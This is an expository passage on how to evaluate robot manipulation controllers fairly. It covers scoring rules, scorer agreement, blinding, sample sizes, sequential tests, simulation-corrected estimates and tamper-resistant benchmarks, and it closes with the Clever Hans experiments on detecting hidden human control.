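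*Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives scoring rules for a robot that inserts a marker pen into a holder. The scale has eight levels, from no useful approach (0) to a fully inserted marker that the robot has released (7). If the robot presses the marker against the holder but the tip never enters the hole, the run stays at level 3. If the marker ends up back on the table, the run gets at most level 2.

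An automatic judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, assigned the levels from video and other records of each run. On 19 runs that a person had also graded, it gave the same level in 12 and was within one level in 18. The team's audits focused on flagged and uncertain labels, so agreement on typical runs may be better. The success rates don't depend on Gemini's grades, because the robot's operator decides whether a run reached level 7.

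A precise criterion isn't necessarily a good one. Kress-Gazit and colleagues also wrote rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that must hold over time. In one task, a robot had to push a bowl, preferably without touching the table. The rule required the gripper to be above a set height whenever the contact sensor read above 100. Software can check this without a human scorer and calculate the margin by which a run passes.

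The sensor reads about 20 when the gripper touches nothing, so a run in which the robot misses the bowl completely passes with a margin of about 80, while runs with contact have margins near zero. One controller missed the bowl in nine runs. The rule correctly shows that the robot didn't touch the table, but evaluators still need a separate criterion for whether the bowl moved.

### Measuring agreement between scorers

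To find out whether a criterion is clear enough, evaluators can have two people score the same runs separately. Suppose they watch 100 attempts to put a cup on a tray:

| | Second scorer: success | Second scorer: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First scorer: success** | 70 | 8 | 78 |
| **First scorer: failure** | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| **Total** | 78 | 22 | 100 |

They agree on 84 runs. That sounds high, but both call most runs a success, so they would often agree even if their verdicts were unrelated. The expected agreement by chance is

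$$p_e = 0.78 \times 0.78 + 0.22 \times 0.22 \approx 0.657.$$

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how far the observed agreement $p_o$ exceeds chance, as a share of the largest possible excess:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.84 - 0.657}{1 - 0.657} \approx 0.53.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Here, agreement was weak mainly on the failures. The second scorer agreed with only 14 of the 22 failures recorded by the first. This disagreement doesn't show in the success rate, which was 78% for both scorers.

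Kappa also depends on how common successes are. With the same 84% agreement, it would be 0.68 if each scorer passed half of the runs, but 0.11 if each passed 90%. Evaluators should therefore publish the whole table along with kappa. In the SafeStage test, kappa between the reviewers' labels and the automatic rules is about 0.91, perhaps partly because the reviewers had a specific safety condition for each task.

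High agreement between scorers doesn't prove that they are right. If a robot hand hovers near an object without gripping it, two people watching from the same camera could both call it a grasp in every run and agree perfectly.

Disagreement, on the other hand, does limit what a test of an automatic judge can show. Suppose that each scorer gives the wrong verdict at the same rate $e$, on random runs and independently of the other. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, so

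$$2e(1-e) = 0.16,$$

which gives an $e$ of about 0.088. A perfect automatic judge would then appear to be wrong in about 9% of runs when tested against either scorer. A judge could get a disagreement rate as low as PROVE's 3.2% only by reproducing some of that scorer's mistakes.

A third scorer can settle the 16 disputed runs, but won't catch the runs on which the first two scorers made the same mistake. If the disputes have a common cause, such as cups that lean against the edge of the tray, it is better to clarify the criterion and rescore all 100 runs. Scorers shouldn't revise the criterion while they can see which controller would benefit.

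### What the scorer expects

Rosenthal and Fode's *The Effect of Experimenter Bias on the Performance of the Albino Rat* (1963) is the classic demonstration of expectation effects. Twelve psychology students each trained five rats to choose the darker arm of a T-shaped maze. Half the students believed their rats came from a strain that was good at mazes, and half believed theirs came from a bad one, but the experimenters had divided ordinary rats between them at random. Over five days of ten trials each, the supposedly bright rats averaged about 2.3 correct choices a day and the supposedly dull ones about 1.5.

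The students may have scored the "bright" rats more generously. They may also have handled them more gently, in which case the rats really did perform better. A robot doesn't respond to gentle handling, but the person running the test can still affect whether it succeeds by where exactly they put the cup.

In *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences*, Holman, Head and colleagues (2015) looked for the same effect in published research by comparing 83 pairs of similar studies in evolutionary biology, one blind and one not. The non-blind studies reported effects 27% larger on average. The comparison wasn't randomised, and teams that work blind may also be more careful in other ways. Neither study involved robots, so the figures don't show how large the bias is in robotics.

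An evaluator's expectations can affect how they set up a robot test, whether they stop a run early, and how they score a borderline result. The starting arrangement can strongly affect the success rate. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two shirt-folding controllers five times from each of five starting positions. The controllers had similar overall success rates, 72% and 80%. Both succeeded every time from three of the positions, but from the other two, the first succeeded in only three of ten runs and the second in five of ten. An evaluator who gave one controller more of the easy positions could make it look much better without scoring any run incorrectly.

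The person who sets up the scene has to be blind to which controller is being tested, because hiding its name only from someone who scores videos afterwards wouldn't prevent bias in the setup. Kress-Gazit and colleagues also advise against using the people who recorded the training demonstrations as evaluators, because they know how to arrange the robot and its surroundings for the best chance of success.

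### Blind comparisons within one laboratory

One recommended procedure is a blind A/B test, in which the evaluator alternates between the controllers in the same session without knowing which one is running. To repeat a starting arrangement, the evaluator lays a saved photograph over the live camera image and moves the objects until they match the photograph.

Alternating between controllers also protects against changes in the room. In the shirt test, the first controller had succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four starting positions. After the laboratory was reorganised, the team repeated part of the test from the same positions, and the controller failed all eight runs. If the team had tested one controller before the reorganisation and the other after it, the second would have looked far worse for reasons unrelated to its training.

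Their example report compares two controllers on the energy-bar task. The evaluator did not help train them or record the demonstrations. Each controller had 20 runs, two from each of ten starting scenes, spread over two days. Controller A succeeded in 13 runs and controller B in 14, a difference too small to show that either was better.

The scorer's notes were more informative. Six of A's seven failures were missed grasps or early drops. B picked up the bar in all 20 runs but failed six times by moving away from the tray or putting the bar in the wrong place. To improve the controllers, a team would work on A's grip and teach B where to put the bar.

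Ankile and colleagues also hid the controllers' identities and reshuffled the labels for every starting arrangement. They were comparing an existing method with their own, Mulligan, which chooses the arrangements from which a person should give a robot more training. Expectations are most likely to favour one side in this kind of comparison.

The operator places the objects according to a card, and each controller then runs from that placement under an anonymous label such as A or B. The labels change with each new placement, so an operator who decides that A is the better controller can't carry that belief to the next one. The operator records outcomes only by label. After the session, the team opens the sealed list that matches labels to controllers.

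Testing an old and a new controller from the same starting arrangements produces paired results, which support a sharper comparison than two separate success rates. Suppose that from 50 arrangements, both controllers succeed in 20, both fail in 12, only the new one succeeds in 14, and only the old one succeeds in 4. The 32 arrangements where both had the same outcome don't help decide which controller is better. If the two were equally good, each of the other 18 would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would happen about 3% of the time. This calculation is called McNemar's test.

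The team scored 2,550 runs on three real tasks: inserting the marker, placing a nut on a peg and fitting a cable into two clips. One controller combined Mulligan with a second technique that chooses among several possible movements. At the end of training, its success rates were 34, 10 and 16 percentage points higher than the existing method's.

In the nut results, the measured gap between the methods depended on which sessions were compared. In one round of testing, the combined method succeeded in 62 of 100 runs and the existing one in 49 of 100, a gap of 13 percentage points, but these totals pooled runs from different sessions. In the only session that included both, the combined method succeeded in 31 of 50 runs and the existing one in 20 of 50, a gap of 22 points. Ankile and colleagues used only shared sessions for their paired tests.

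The evaluators also kept human takeovers out of the scored runs. Operators step in when they expect a failure, but some of those runs would have succeeded, so counting every takeover as a failure would make the controller's failure rate look too high.

### RoboArena: many evaluators, many tasks

A single laboratory can keep conditions constant, but its scorers may share scoring habits, and its tasks may suit some controllers better than others. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) spreads the evaluation across seven universities that use the same model of robot arm. A central server picks two of seven controllers at random, and the evaluator sees only their network addresses. The evaluator sets up a scene and writes an instruction, both freely chosen, then runs both controllers from closely matched starting positions.

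The evaluator then gives each controller a progress score from 0 to 100, says which was better, and explains why. The team calls this double-blind. Blinding was particularly important because Pertsch, who ran some of the evaluations, was also first author of the paper behind the strongest of the seven controllers.

In 11% of comparisons, the evaluator's preference didn't match the progress scores, either because the two controllers scored equally or because the preferred one scored lower. Evaluators explained their preferences in writing. In one comparison, both controllers finished the task, but one dropped a computer mouse too early and had to pick it up again. In others, the evaluator preferred the faster or more decisive movement.

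Preferences therefore capture some of how a robot does a task, which a yes-or-no verdict misses. But the team let evaluators decide what "better" meant. Random differences in their tastes tend to average out over hundreds of comparisons, but if most evaluators like confident movement, the ranking will favour controllers that move confidently, even when a slower one is just as reliable.

To turn the preferences into a ranking, the team started from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each controller an ability $\theta$ and sets the probability that evaluators prefer A to B at

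$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\theta_A - \theta_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

In the model, an ability difference of 1 gives the better controller a 73% chance of winning. The model applies to comparisons made under the same conditions, but conditions differ when one evaluator asks for a drawer to be closed and another asks for a cloth to be placed on a screwdriver. Evaluators learn little about the controllers' abilities from a task so easy that both nearly always complete it, or so hard that neither can.

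Atreya and colleagues therefore added hidden groups of tasks with different difficulties. Within a group, controller A wins if it solves the task and controller B doesn't. If A solves 80% of the tasks in one group and B solves 50%, A wins with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and B with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. On easier tasks that they solve 98% and 92% of the time, the probabilities fall to about 0.08 and 0.02. An algorithm estimates both the groups and the controllers' abilities from the preferences, so nobody has to label the tasks by difficulty.

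To check the ranking, the evaluators also ran the other five controllers on each of the 612 tasks, for a total of 4,284 runs. The team ranked all seven by average progress score and treated that order as correct. Rankings from the paired comparisons were closer to this order than those from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per controller, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good match.

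This supports the claim that comparing two controllers at a time gives nearly the same ranking as testing all seven on everything, but it is weaker evidence that the ranking is correct. The reference order came from the same group of evaluators and the same tasks as the paired comparisons, so any scoring habit the evaluators shared would affect both. The conventional test used different tasks, which put it at a disadvantage.

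The paper's text also gives no confidence intervals for the ranking, so readers will find it hard to tell which neighbouring controllers really differ. Seven controllers form 21 pairs, and each pair was compared about 29 times on average. If evaluators preferred one controller in 60% of 29 comparisons, the margin of error would be about ±18 percentage points. The full ranking is more certain, because each controller was also compared with five others, but readers can't tell by how much.

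*RoboColosseum* (2026), which describes another system for testing robots at many sites, points out that RoboArena uses only one type of robot and makes it hard to vary one condition at a time. Atreya and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They also haven't tested what happens if an evaluator deliberately gives false or random answers. This could become a problem because evaluators earn a credit for each comparison, which they can use to have their own controllers tested.

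### When blinding fails

Someone who has watched a controller for weeks may recognise it even under an anonymous label from how the robot moves, such as how it hesitates above the table. Evaluators can check for this by asking scorers to guess which controller they saw. If scorers guess correctly much more often than chance, the test wasn't really blind.

A team can hide a controller's style of movement from scorers by giving them only photographs of the scene before and after the run, but this also hides any collisions or repeated attempts. One person could score the final state from photographs while another scores how the controller reached it from video. For close comparisons, the team could also bring in scorers who have never seen the controllers.

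Publishing videos of test runs also lets outsiders check the scoring. Ankile and colleagues released a recording of every scored run, along with its outcome and starting arrangement. Anyone can rescore the runs and calculate how often their verdicts match the original operator's, although they can see only what the cameras recorded.

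## How many trials are needed, and who should run them

Even if every verdict is correct, a success rate from a few runs is uncertain. A robot that put the cup on the tray in 18 of 20 runs might succeed in only 15 of the next 20. Many robotics papers rely on tests of about this size, and *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) gives 20 to 30 runs on a real robot as typical. In Abuelsamen's survey of robot hands, only 70 of 113 papers state how many trials a reported rate is based on.

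### What 20 runs can establish

Suppose each run succeeds with the same probability $p$, whatever happened in the other runs. The number of successes $S$ in $n$ runs then follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(S = k) = \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

The exact binomial interval, or Clopper–Pearson interval, contains the values of $p$ that fit reasonably well with the observed result. For 18 successes in 20 runs, the lower end is the rate at which 18 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the rate at which 18 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time:

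$$P(S \ge 18 \mid p_L) = 0.025, \qquad P(S \le 18 \mid p_U) = 0.025.$$

Solving these equations gives an interval from about 68% to 99%. If evaluators calculated an interval this way for each of many tests, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

If a robot succeeds in all 20 runs, only the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its success rate $p$ needs to be calculated, because the upper end is 1. Setting $p^{20} = 0.025$ gives $p \approx 0.83$, so the robot may still fail about one run in six.

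| Result | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 19% to 81% |
| 18 of 20 | 68% to 99% |
| 20 of 20 | 83% to 100% |
| 70 of 100 | 60% to 79% |
| 90 of 100 | 82% to 95% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 88% to 92% |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many runs.

Comparing two controllers takes even more runs. If one succeeds in 18 of 20 runs and the other in 14, two equally good controllers would still produce a gap at least that large about 24% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 70% and 80% at the usual 5% significance level, a team needs roughly 290 runs of each controller.

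If failures are dangerous, evaluators mainly want to know how often they could happen. After $n$ runs without a failure, the highest failure rate $f$ that remains plausible satisfies

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05.$$

For small $f$, the logarithm of $1-f$ is close to $-f$, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to $-3$, so $f \approx 3/n$. Twenty runs without a failure are therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as about 15%. The 17% implied by the table is higher because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% at each end. Showing that a robot drops fewer than 1% of cups takes about 300 runs without a drop, or about 475 if it drops one cup.

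### Runs that aren't independent

These formulas assume that the runs are independent, but in robot tests they often aren't. In *RoboChallenge*, Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025) report that one controller's measured success rate can go from 0% to 100% between tests with the same task and objects. If the runs were independent and the true rate were 50%, 20 failures in a row would happen about once in a million tests, so something that affected all the runs in a test must have changed.

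The shared cause can be the scene. If a controller always succeeds from one starting position and always fails from another, repeating the first position 20 times adds almost nothing to a single run. Statisticians express the loss as an effective number of runs:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of runs in each scene and $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes in the same scene. With 20 runs in each of five scenes and a correlation of 0.3, 100 runs are worth only about 15 independent ones. A hundred different scenes with one run each would keep the full 100.

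Runs from a single day share lighting and camera position. Hardware also changes during a test, as when gripper pads wear smooth or motors overheat, so later runs may fail more often than earlier ones. Evaluators can address both problems by spreading the runs over scenes, days and machines. How widely they need to spread them depends on the claim they are testing. Repeating one scene is fine for a factory robot that will only work in that scene, but is poor evidence about a robot for people's homes.

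Even a perfectly measured success rate applies only to one trained controller. Training involves random choices, so a second controller trained on the same data may do better or worse. *RoboDojo* (2026) lets participants in its simulated tests submit either three separately trained versions or one version tested with three random seeds. A claim about a training method requires the first option, which shows how much results vary between training runs, because the second shows only how much they vary between tests of the same version.

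### Toyota's 1,800 runs

In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, Toyota Research Institute's LBM Team (2025) ran far more trials than usual to evaluate large behaviour models, which are controllers trained on many tasks at once. The team trained these models on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. It mainly asked whether such a model, after some further training on one task, does that task better than a controller trained on that task alone.

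The team ran every controller once from each starting arrangement, in random order and without telling the evaluator which controller was running. Each controller had 50 runs per task and condition, for a total of 1,800 real runs, and the team added more than 47,000 simulated runs.

A second group of people rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real runs, including some from earlier rounds of testing. They disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3% of these runs, and with 6.3% of the answers to more detailed questions. That first disagreement rate is small compared with the uncertainty from the number of runs, since 25 successes in 50 runs are compatible with a true success rate of about 36% to 64%.

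The broadly trained models did better on average. On five new tasks with many steps, such as coring and slicing an apple, their advantage was statistically significant on two when the team compared success rates and on four when it compared the share of steps completed. The controllers may still have differed on the other tasks, because with 50 runs each and success rates near 50%, the difference must be about 27 points for a standard test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

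This is why the team warns that "many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise". Suppose a new method raises the true success rate from 45% to 55%, and each controller gets 20 runs. The better controller will still score lower about one time in five. In other tests it will score 30 points higher, and researchers are more likely to publish those results. Published papers would then report large improvements that later tests fail to reproduce.

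More runs don't protect against every mistake. After the 1,800-run evaluation, the team found that a coding error had scaled some of the training data incorrectly, so they had precisely measured a slightly faulty model. Repeating the real tests would have cost too much, so they compared the faulty and corrected versions in simulation. The two differed little in ordinary conditions, but the corrected model did better with unfamiliar lighting, colours and objects.

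### Why stopping at a good moment misleads

Robot time is expensive, so evaluators want to stop as soon as the result is clear. But checking the results repeatedly and stopping when one controller happens to be ahead makes a false winner more likely. Suppose two controllers are equally good, and a team applies an ordinary test at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches of runs. If the team stops at the first significant result, it will wrongly declare a winner about 19% of the time, because each check is another chance to stop on a lead that later runs would have erased.

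A sequential test sets a stricter threshold that allows for repeated checks. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, introduced one called N-SCORE. It works like a series of bets that the new controller is better than the old one. The starting stake is $X_0 = 1$. After each pair of runs, the stake changes according to the new controller's score $r_1$ and the old one's score $r_0$, both between 0 and 1:

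$$X_{n+1} = \bigl(1 + \xi\,(r_1 - r_0)\bigr) X_n.$$

The method must set the size of the bet, $\xi$, between 0 and 1 before the next pair is observed. If the new controller isn't better on average, the stake isn't expected to grow, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Evaluators can therefore check after every pair and declare the new controller better once the stake reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of a false claim.

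Suppose $\xi = 0.5$ and each run scores 1 for success or 0 for failure. If only the new controller succeeds, the stake rises by half. If only the old one succeeds, the stake halves, and if both have the same outcome, it doesn't change. Eight wins for the new controller and no losses raise the stake from 1 to 25.6, which is enough to stop. If the new controller loses once before then, it needs ten wins.

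Graded scores speed this up because they use pairs in which both controllers fail. If the new controller completes six of eight steps and the old one completes two, the pair is a tie under success-or-failure scoring, but the graded scores differ by 0.5, which raises the stake by a quarter.

Snyder and colleagues replayed the recorded results of ten comparisons from the Toyota study, five on real robots and five in simulation. They counted how many runs each method would have used:

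| Method | Real runs | Simulated runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs | 500 | 2,000 |
| STEP, a sequential test of success or failure | 376 | 1,280 |
| N-SCORE with graded scores | 286 | 598 |

Most of the benefit here comes from the graded scores and early stopping rather than from N-SCORE's way of betting. With the same graded scores, an older sequential method, WSR, needed 260 real runs and 604 simulated ones. N-SCORE had a clearer advantage on data from RoboArena, the network of university laboratories. It separated four controllers in 1,419 runs, while WSR used 1,881 and still couldn't separate two of them.

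Graded scores can give a decision sooner, but they may not measure what the user cares about. On the apple task, they gave a decision after 29 pairs, whereas scoring only success or failure gave none after 50. The 29 pairs show that one controller gets further on average, but someone who needs a sliced apple cares whether the controller finishes. Evaluators therefore have to choose the score before the test. They should also be cautious about success rates from tests that stop early, since stopping when one controller pulls ahead tends to exaggerate its lead.

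### Ranking more than two controllers

Comparing every pair among fifteen controllers takes 105 comparisons. If each has a 5% chance of a false result, several will probably be false. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted total risk among the comparisons. With four controllers and a total risk of 10%, each of the six pairs gets about 1.7%, so each needs more runs to reach a conclusion.

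Badithela and colleagues' method, AnyRank, uses the same sequential bets but reallocates risk from settled comparisons to open ones. In its simplest version, once one of six pairs is settled, the other five split the whole 10% risk equally, at 2% each. AnyRank also favours running the controllers whose comparisons are closest to a decision. Evaluators can stop at any time and get a partial ranking, with the unresolved controllers grouped together.

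Results from simulation or earlier tests can guide how AnyRank divides the risk at the start. If they are misleading, the method may need more runs, but the 10% limit still holds. Even accurate predictions may save few runs. In a towel-folding test, predictions that matched the real results well reduced the number of runs only from 204 to 195.

The share of runs that AnyRank saves over the Bonferroni correction varies just as much. It saved about 50% for four controllers from RoboArena. In a synthetic test with 20 controllers and at most 500 runs of each, it used 9,075 runs, compared with 9,220 for the Bonferroni correction, though it also settled seven more pairs.

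AnyRank also shows how little some public rankings establish. After a total of 5,106 runs across seven RoboArena controllers, the method's standard version put the top five in one group, followed by the sixth and then the seventh. RoboArena's leaderboard method ranked all seven individually, but its order within the top five had changed since 2,450 runs. That order is a reasonable best guess, but thousands of runs didn't establish that the second-place controller is better than the fourth.

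The 10% limit describes how often the method would make any mistake over many uses, not the probability that one particular ranking is wrong. N-SCORE and AnyRank also assume independent runs, so neither can make up for testing in only one scene on one day.

### Adding simulated runs to real ones

A simulator can supply thousands of runs cheaply, but its success rate may be wrong. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a small number of real runs to correct it. Their method, SureSim, recreates each real scene in the simulator, so that every real run has a simulated partner. The simulator then runs many more scenes that nobody tests in reality. In its simpler form, the estimate is

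$$\hat{\mu} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j}_{\text{extra simulated runs}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (Y_i - f_i)}_{\text{correction from the pairs}},$$

where $Y_i$ is the result of a real run and each $f$ is a simulated result.

For example, suppose a team has 50 pairs and 1,000 extra simulated runs, of which 80% succeed. The pairs turn out as follows:

| | Simulated success | Simulated failure |
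|---|---|---|
| **Real success** | 31 | 1 |
| **Real failure** | 8 | 10 |

The real robot succeeded in 32 of 50 runs and the simulated one in 39, so the correction is $(32 - 39)/50 = -14$ points. The corrected estimate is $80 - 14 = 66\%$, with a standard error of 5.8 points. The real runs alone give 64%, with a standard error of 6.8 points. Reducing that error to 5.8 points using only real runs would take about 68 of them.

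The gain comes from the 41 pairs in which the two results agree. If the simulated results had been unrelated to the real ones, the standard error would have risen to about 9 points, and the team would have done better to ignore the simulator. Extra simulated runs can't fix this because they only make the first term of the formula more precise, while the uncertainty in the correction depends on the number of real runs.

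In the study, a robot arm picked up objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and put them on a plate or in a box. With 60 pairs, SureSim reduced the number of real runs needed by more than 25% for one controller and more than 20% for another. For the second controller, the correlation between real and simulated results was 0.59. When the team left out the hardest of the four starting positions, the correlation fell to about zero and the savings disappeared, although the robot, controller and simulator hadn't changed. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a simulator that was useful in one test will be useful in the next.

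The method also requires the extra simulated scenes to represent the same range of situations as the real ones. The study only approximated this. The team had about 120 real objects and took about 2,100 extra ones from a separate collection of digital models, after removing types that had no real counterpart.

The correction applies to one controller, one range of scenes, one simulator and one scoring rule, and is no longer valid when any of these changes. The controller may learn a movement during retraining that the simulator handles badly, or a repair to the physics engine may remove the error that the correction compensated for. In either case, the team needs new pairs. A correction for a faulty judge has the same weakness.

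### Attempts that nobody reports

All these calculations assume that the team reports every run. A controller with a true success rate of 70% has only a 3.5% chance of succeeding in 18 or more of 20 runs. If a team repeats the 20-run test ten times, the chance that at least one test goes that well is about 30%. A reader who sees only the best test can't tell from its results that the team ran others.

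ManipulationNet is designed to prevent such selection while letting teams use their own robots in their own laboratories. The organisers provide standard objects for each task (Chen, Kimble and colleagues, *ManipulationNet*, 2026). One set has steel pegs in five shapes and a transparent board whose holes leave between 3 mm and 0.02 mm of clearance. The team connects a camera, separate from the robot, to a client program that communicates with the organisers' server.

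Starting the client registers a trial immediately, and each team has a limited number of trials per period, so a team can't record 50 attempts and register the best one afterwards. The team also has to show the camera a random one-time code sent by the server, so the video can't be older than the trial.

During the run, the client reports each stage of the task to the server. At random moments, the server requests the hash of a video frame, a short string calculated from the image data. Changing even one byte of the image produces a different hash. After the run, the client sends a hash of the whole video before uploading it, so the team can't use a slow upload to edit the recording without detection.

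A central committee then checks that the code is visible, the files match their hashes, and the video agrees with the reported stages at the corresponding times. Its judges score the run only if it passes these checks, and they use the same rules for every team.

A sceptic who trusts the committee can be fairly confident that the video shows the registered trial, that nobody edited it afterwards, and that the team didn't judge its own trial. The public record may still be selective, because the organisers publish results only with the participants' consent. Teams can also practise without starting the client and register a trial when the robot is working well. None of the three checks would reveal a person off camera controlling the robot.

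### How long success takes

A success rate also depends on how long each attempt is allowed to run. The Toyota team noticed this when its controllers turned a mug upright more often on real robots than in simulation. The person running the real test decided when to end each attempt, while the simulator stopped at a fixed time. When the team counted only the real successes within the simulator's time limit, the real rate was similarly low.

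With a time-to-success curve, evaluators don't have to choose a single time limit. The curve shows the share of all runs that had succeeded by each point in time. Suppose a robot has moved the cup in 20% of runs after 30 seconds, 60% after one minute and 85% after two. An evaluator with a one-minute limit would report 60%, and one with a two-minute limit would report 85%, but the curve shows both. Failed runs stay in the total, so the curve levels off below 100%.

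PhAIL, a robot benchmark, uses such curves together with a human baseline. If a person almost always moves the cup within five seconds, readers can see that a robot with an 85% success rate is still far too slow for a busy café. The curve also shows whether a reported advantage depends on a convenient time limit, but it still relies on correct verdicts and times for each run. The comparison with people also depends on how practised they were and whether they used their own hands or operated the robot's arms, which is usually much slower.

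### Robots that belong to someone else

RoboChallenge keeps the robots and lets outsiders control them over the internet. Its first version had ten robots of four types. Participants receive demonstrations for training and run the controller on their own computers, which receive camera images and send back movement commands. The organisers' staff arrange the objects, watch the runs and score them. They publish the recordings from their initial tests.

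Yakefu and colleagues found that results depended on who arranged the objects. They had three groups test the same controllers: people who had recorded the demonstrations, newcomers who had only read the instructions, and the controllers' developers. The developers got better results. After seeing where the robot succeeded, they placed later objects in similar positions, though the placements still looked random. The newcomers' results were unstable because they didn't know how much the positions were supposed to vary.

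RoboChallenge now has its testers match each scene to a saved image from a demonstration that participants can't use for training. This makes results more repeatable, but because all controllers face the same fixed scenes, participants could eventually tune a controller to them. The organisers say they haven't seen this happen.

The first benchmark has 30 tasks, and the best controller succeeded in 42.67% of its runs. This and the other published rates are consistent with ten runs per task, or 300 in total. That is enough for a useful overall rate, but we could infer very little from five successes in ten runs of a single task.

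A sceptic can watch the recordings instead of trusting the participant's account of what the robot did. But the sceptic still has to trust the participant about what is running at the other end of the connection. Yakefu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't check whether it is the controller the participant named, or even whether a person is helping. Someone could also submit 30 specialised controllers under the name of a single general one.

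*RoboDojo* requires participants to release the exact controller they tested before its results appear on the leaderboard, so other laboratories can repeat the test. The official system calculates the scores, and each controller has to run on three types of robot arm. However, the release rule doesn't apply to private evaluations, so a team could test several controllers and publish only the best.

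To repeat a test, another laboratory also needs the right robot. *RoboColosseum* makes this easier by fixing the sensor inputs and movement commands for each of its four robot types, so the same controller can run at different sites. If a released controller does equally well in a laboratory independent of its developers, the original result is less likely to have come from a lucky set of scenes or a hidden operator.

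## Watching a robot as evidence that it acts alone

Someone watching a robot may see a cup reach the tray without knowing whether the controller or a hidden person put it there. Psychologists in Berlin faced a similar problem in 1904, when they tried to determine whether a horse called Clever Hans was doing arithmetic or responding to cues from people nearby.

### Clever Hans

Wilhelm von Osten taught his horse Hans to answer questions by tapping a hoof. Hans seemed to read, add, know the calendar and recognise musical notes. The psychologist Carl Stumpf assembled 13 experts to investigate, and they found no trickery, according to Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence*.

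*Clever Hans* (1907), by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, describes the tests that explained the horse's performance. Pfungst put questions to Hans when nobody present knew the answer, and again when the questioner did. He alternated the two conditions so that a tired or restless horse would do worse in both.

| Task | Correct when the questioner didn't know | Correct when the questioner knew |
|---|---|---|
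| Reading a number on a card | 8% of 49 | 98% of 42 |
| Finding a word among placards | 0 of 12 | 14 of 14 |
| Adding two numbers | 3 of 31 | 29 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

For the sums, von Osten whispered one number to Hans and Pfungst whispered another, so neither man knew the total.

Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans was right in only two of 35 tests (6%) when he couldn't see the questioner, but in 89% of 56 tests when the questioner stepped into view. He wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort can't explain the difference. (Horse Journals attaches the 6% and 89% to what the questioner knew, but they come from these tests of what Hans could see.)

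The signal was a small movement of the questioner's head. After asking a question, people involuntarily leaned forward, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they raised their heads slightly, and he stopped. Hans ignored most strangers, but once Pfungst had befriended him, he answered Pfungst as readily as he answered his owner. Stumpf recalls in the introduction to *Clever Hans* that a sceptical visitor became convinced once Hans had answered him, although the answer showed only that the visitor was giving the signal too.

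Two of Pfungst's less clear results matter for testing robots. Hans named the right weekday for four of 14 dates, but his keeper was standing nearby and knew the answers for those four. In earlier tests with smaller blinders, Pfungst often couldn't tell whether Hans had peered around the edge. Hans was right in 24% of the 25 tests in which he certainly hadn't seen the questioner and in 72% of the 39 doubtful ones. Counting the doubtful tests as unseen, as von Osten did, would give a success rate of about 53% and make it look as if Hans could often succeed without seeing anyone.

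### Steering, replay, commands and choice

Hans's questioners controlled only when he started and stopped tapping. People can also control a robot to different degrees, so evaluators need a more exact question than "did it act alone?"

An operator can direct a robot's limbs throughout a run. Unitree Robotics, a Chinese manufacturer, showed a system in which operators wear touch-sensitive gloves and sensor straps on their arms, legs and torso. UA.News' *Unitree Robotics' Chinese humanoid robot, the Embodied Avatar V3.0 Guardian* describes robots copying the operators' punches and a somersault.

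A robot that replays motion repeats a recording, and nobody controls it during the run. For *I Am Looking for Your Mind*, researchers had iCub, a humanoid research robot, reproduce head and eye movements recorded from a person in an earlier experiment.

A person can give high-level commands, such as "pick up the cup" and then "put it on the tray", while a learned controller works out the movements. With autonomous choice, the controller also selects these steps, though a person still sets the task before the run. Setting the task is not an intervention, but choosing the next step during the run is.

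Moving the cup while the robot reaches for it distinguishes some of these from others:

| Kind of control | Who or what chooses the next step | Who or what shapes the movement | Response to the moved cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Operator | Operator, with software for balance | Hand follows the cup |
| Replayed motion | Recording | Recording | Hand goes to the old position |
| High-level commands | Operator | Controller | Hand can follow the cup |
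| Autonomous choice | Controller | Controller | Hand can follow the cup |

A single robot can combine several kinds of control. *Tools and methods to study and replicate experiments addressing human social cognition* describes an experiment in which iCub's emotional reactions to videos were programmed, while an experimenter triggered its spoken greetings. Researchers call this use of a hidden operator a Wizard of Oz method. Proof that a program moved iCub's body would not have shown whether a person controlled its speech.

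### How well people recognise an operator

Ciardo, De Tommaso and Wykowska (2022), in *Human-like behavioral variability blurs the distinction between a human and a machine*, tested whether people can tell if a program or a person is controlling a robot's timing. Pairs of participants sat in separate rooms, each beside an iCub robot, and person and robot pressed buttons in response to images on a screen. Either a program or the participant in the other room controlled when the robot pressed its button, and participants had to judge which from the timing alone.

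The program's reaction times fell within the human range but weren't distributed like a person's. Participants recognised more often than chance when a person was controlling the robot, but they couldn't tell when the program was.

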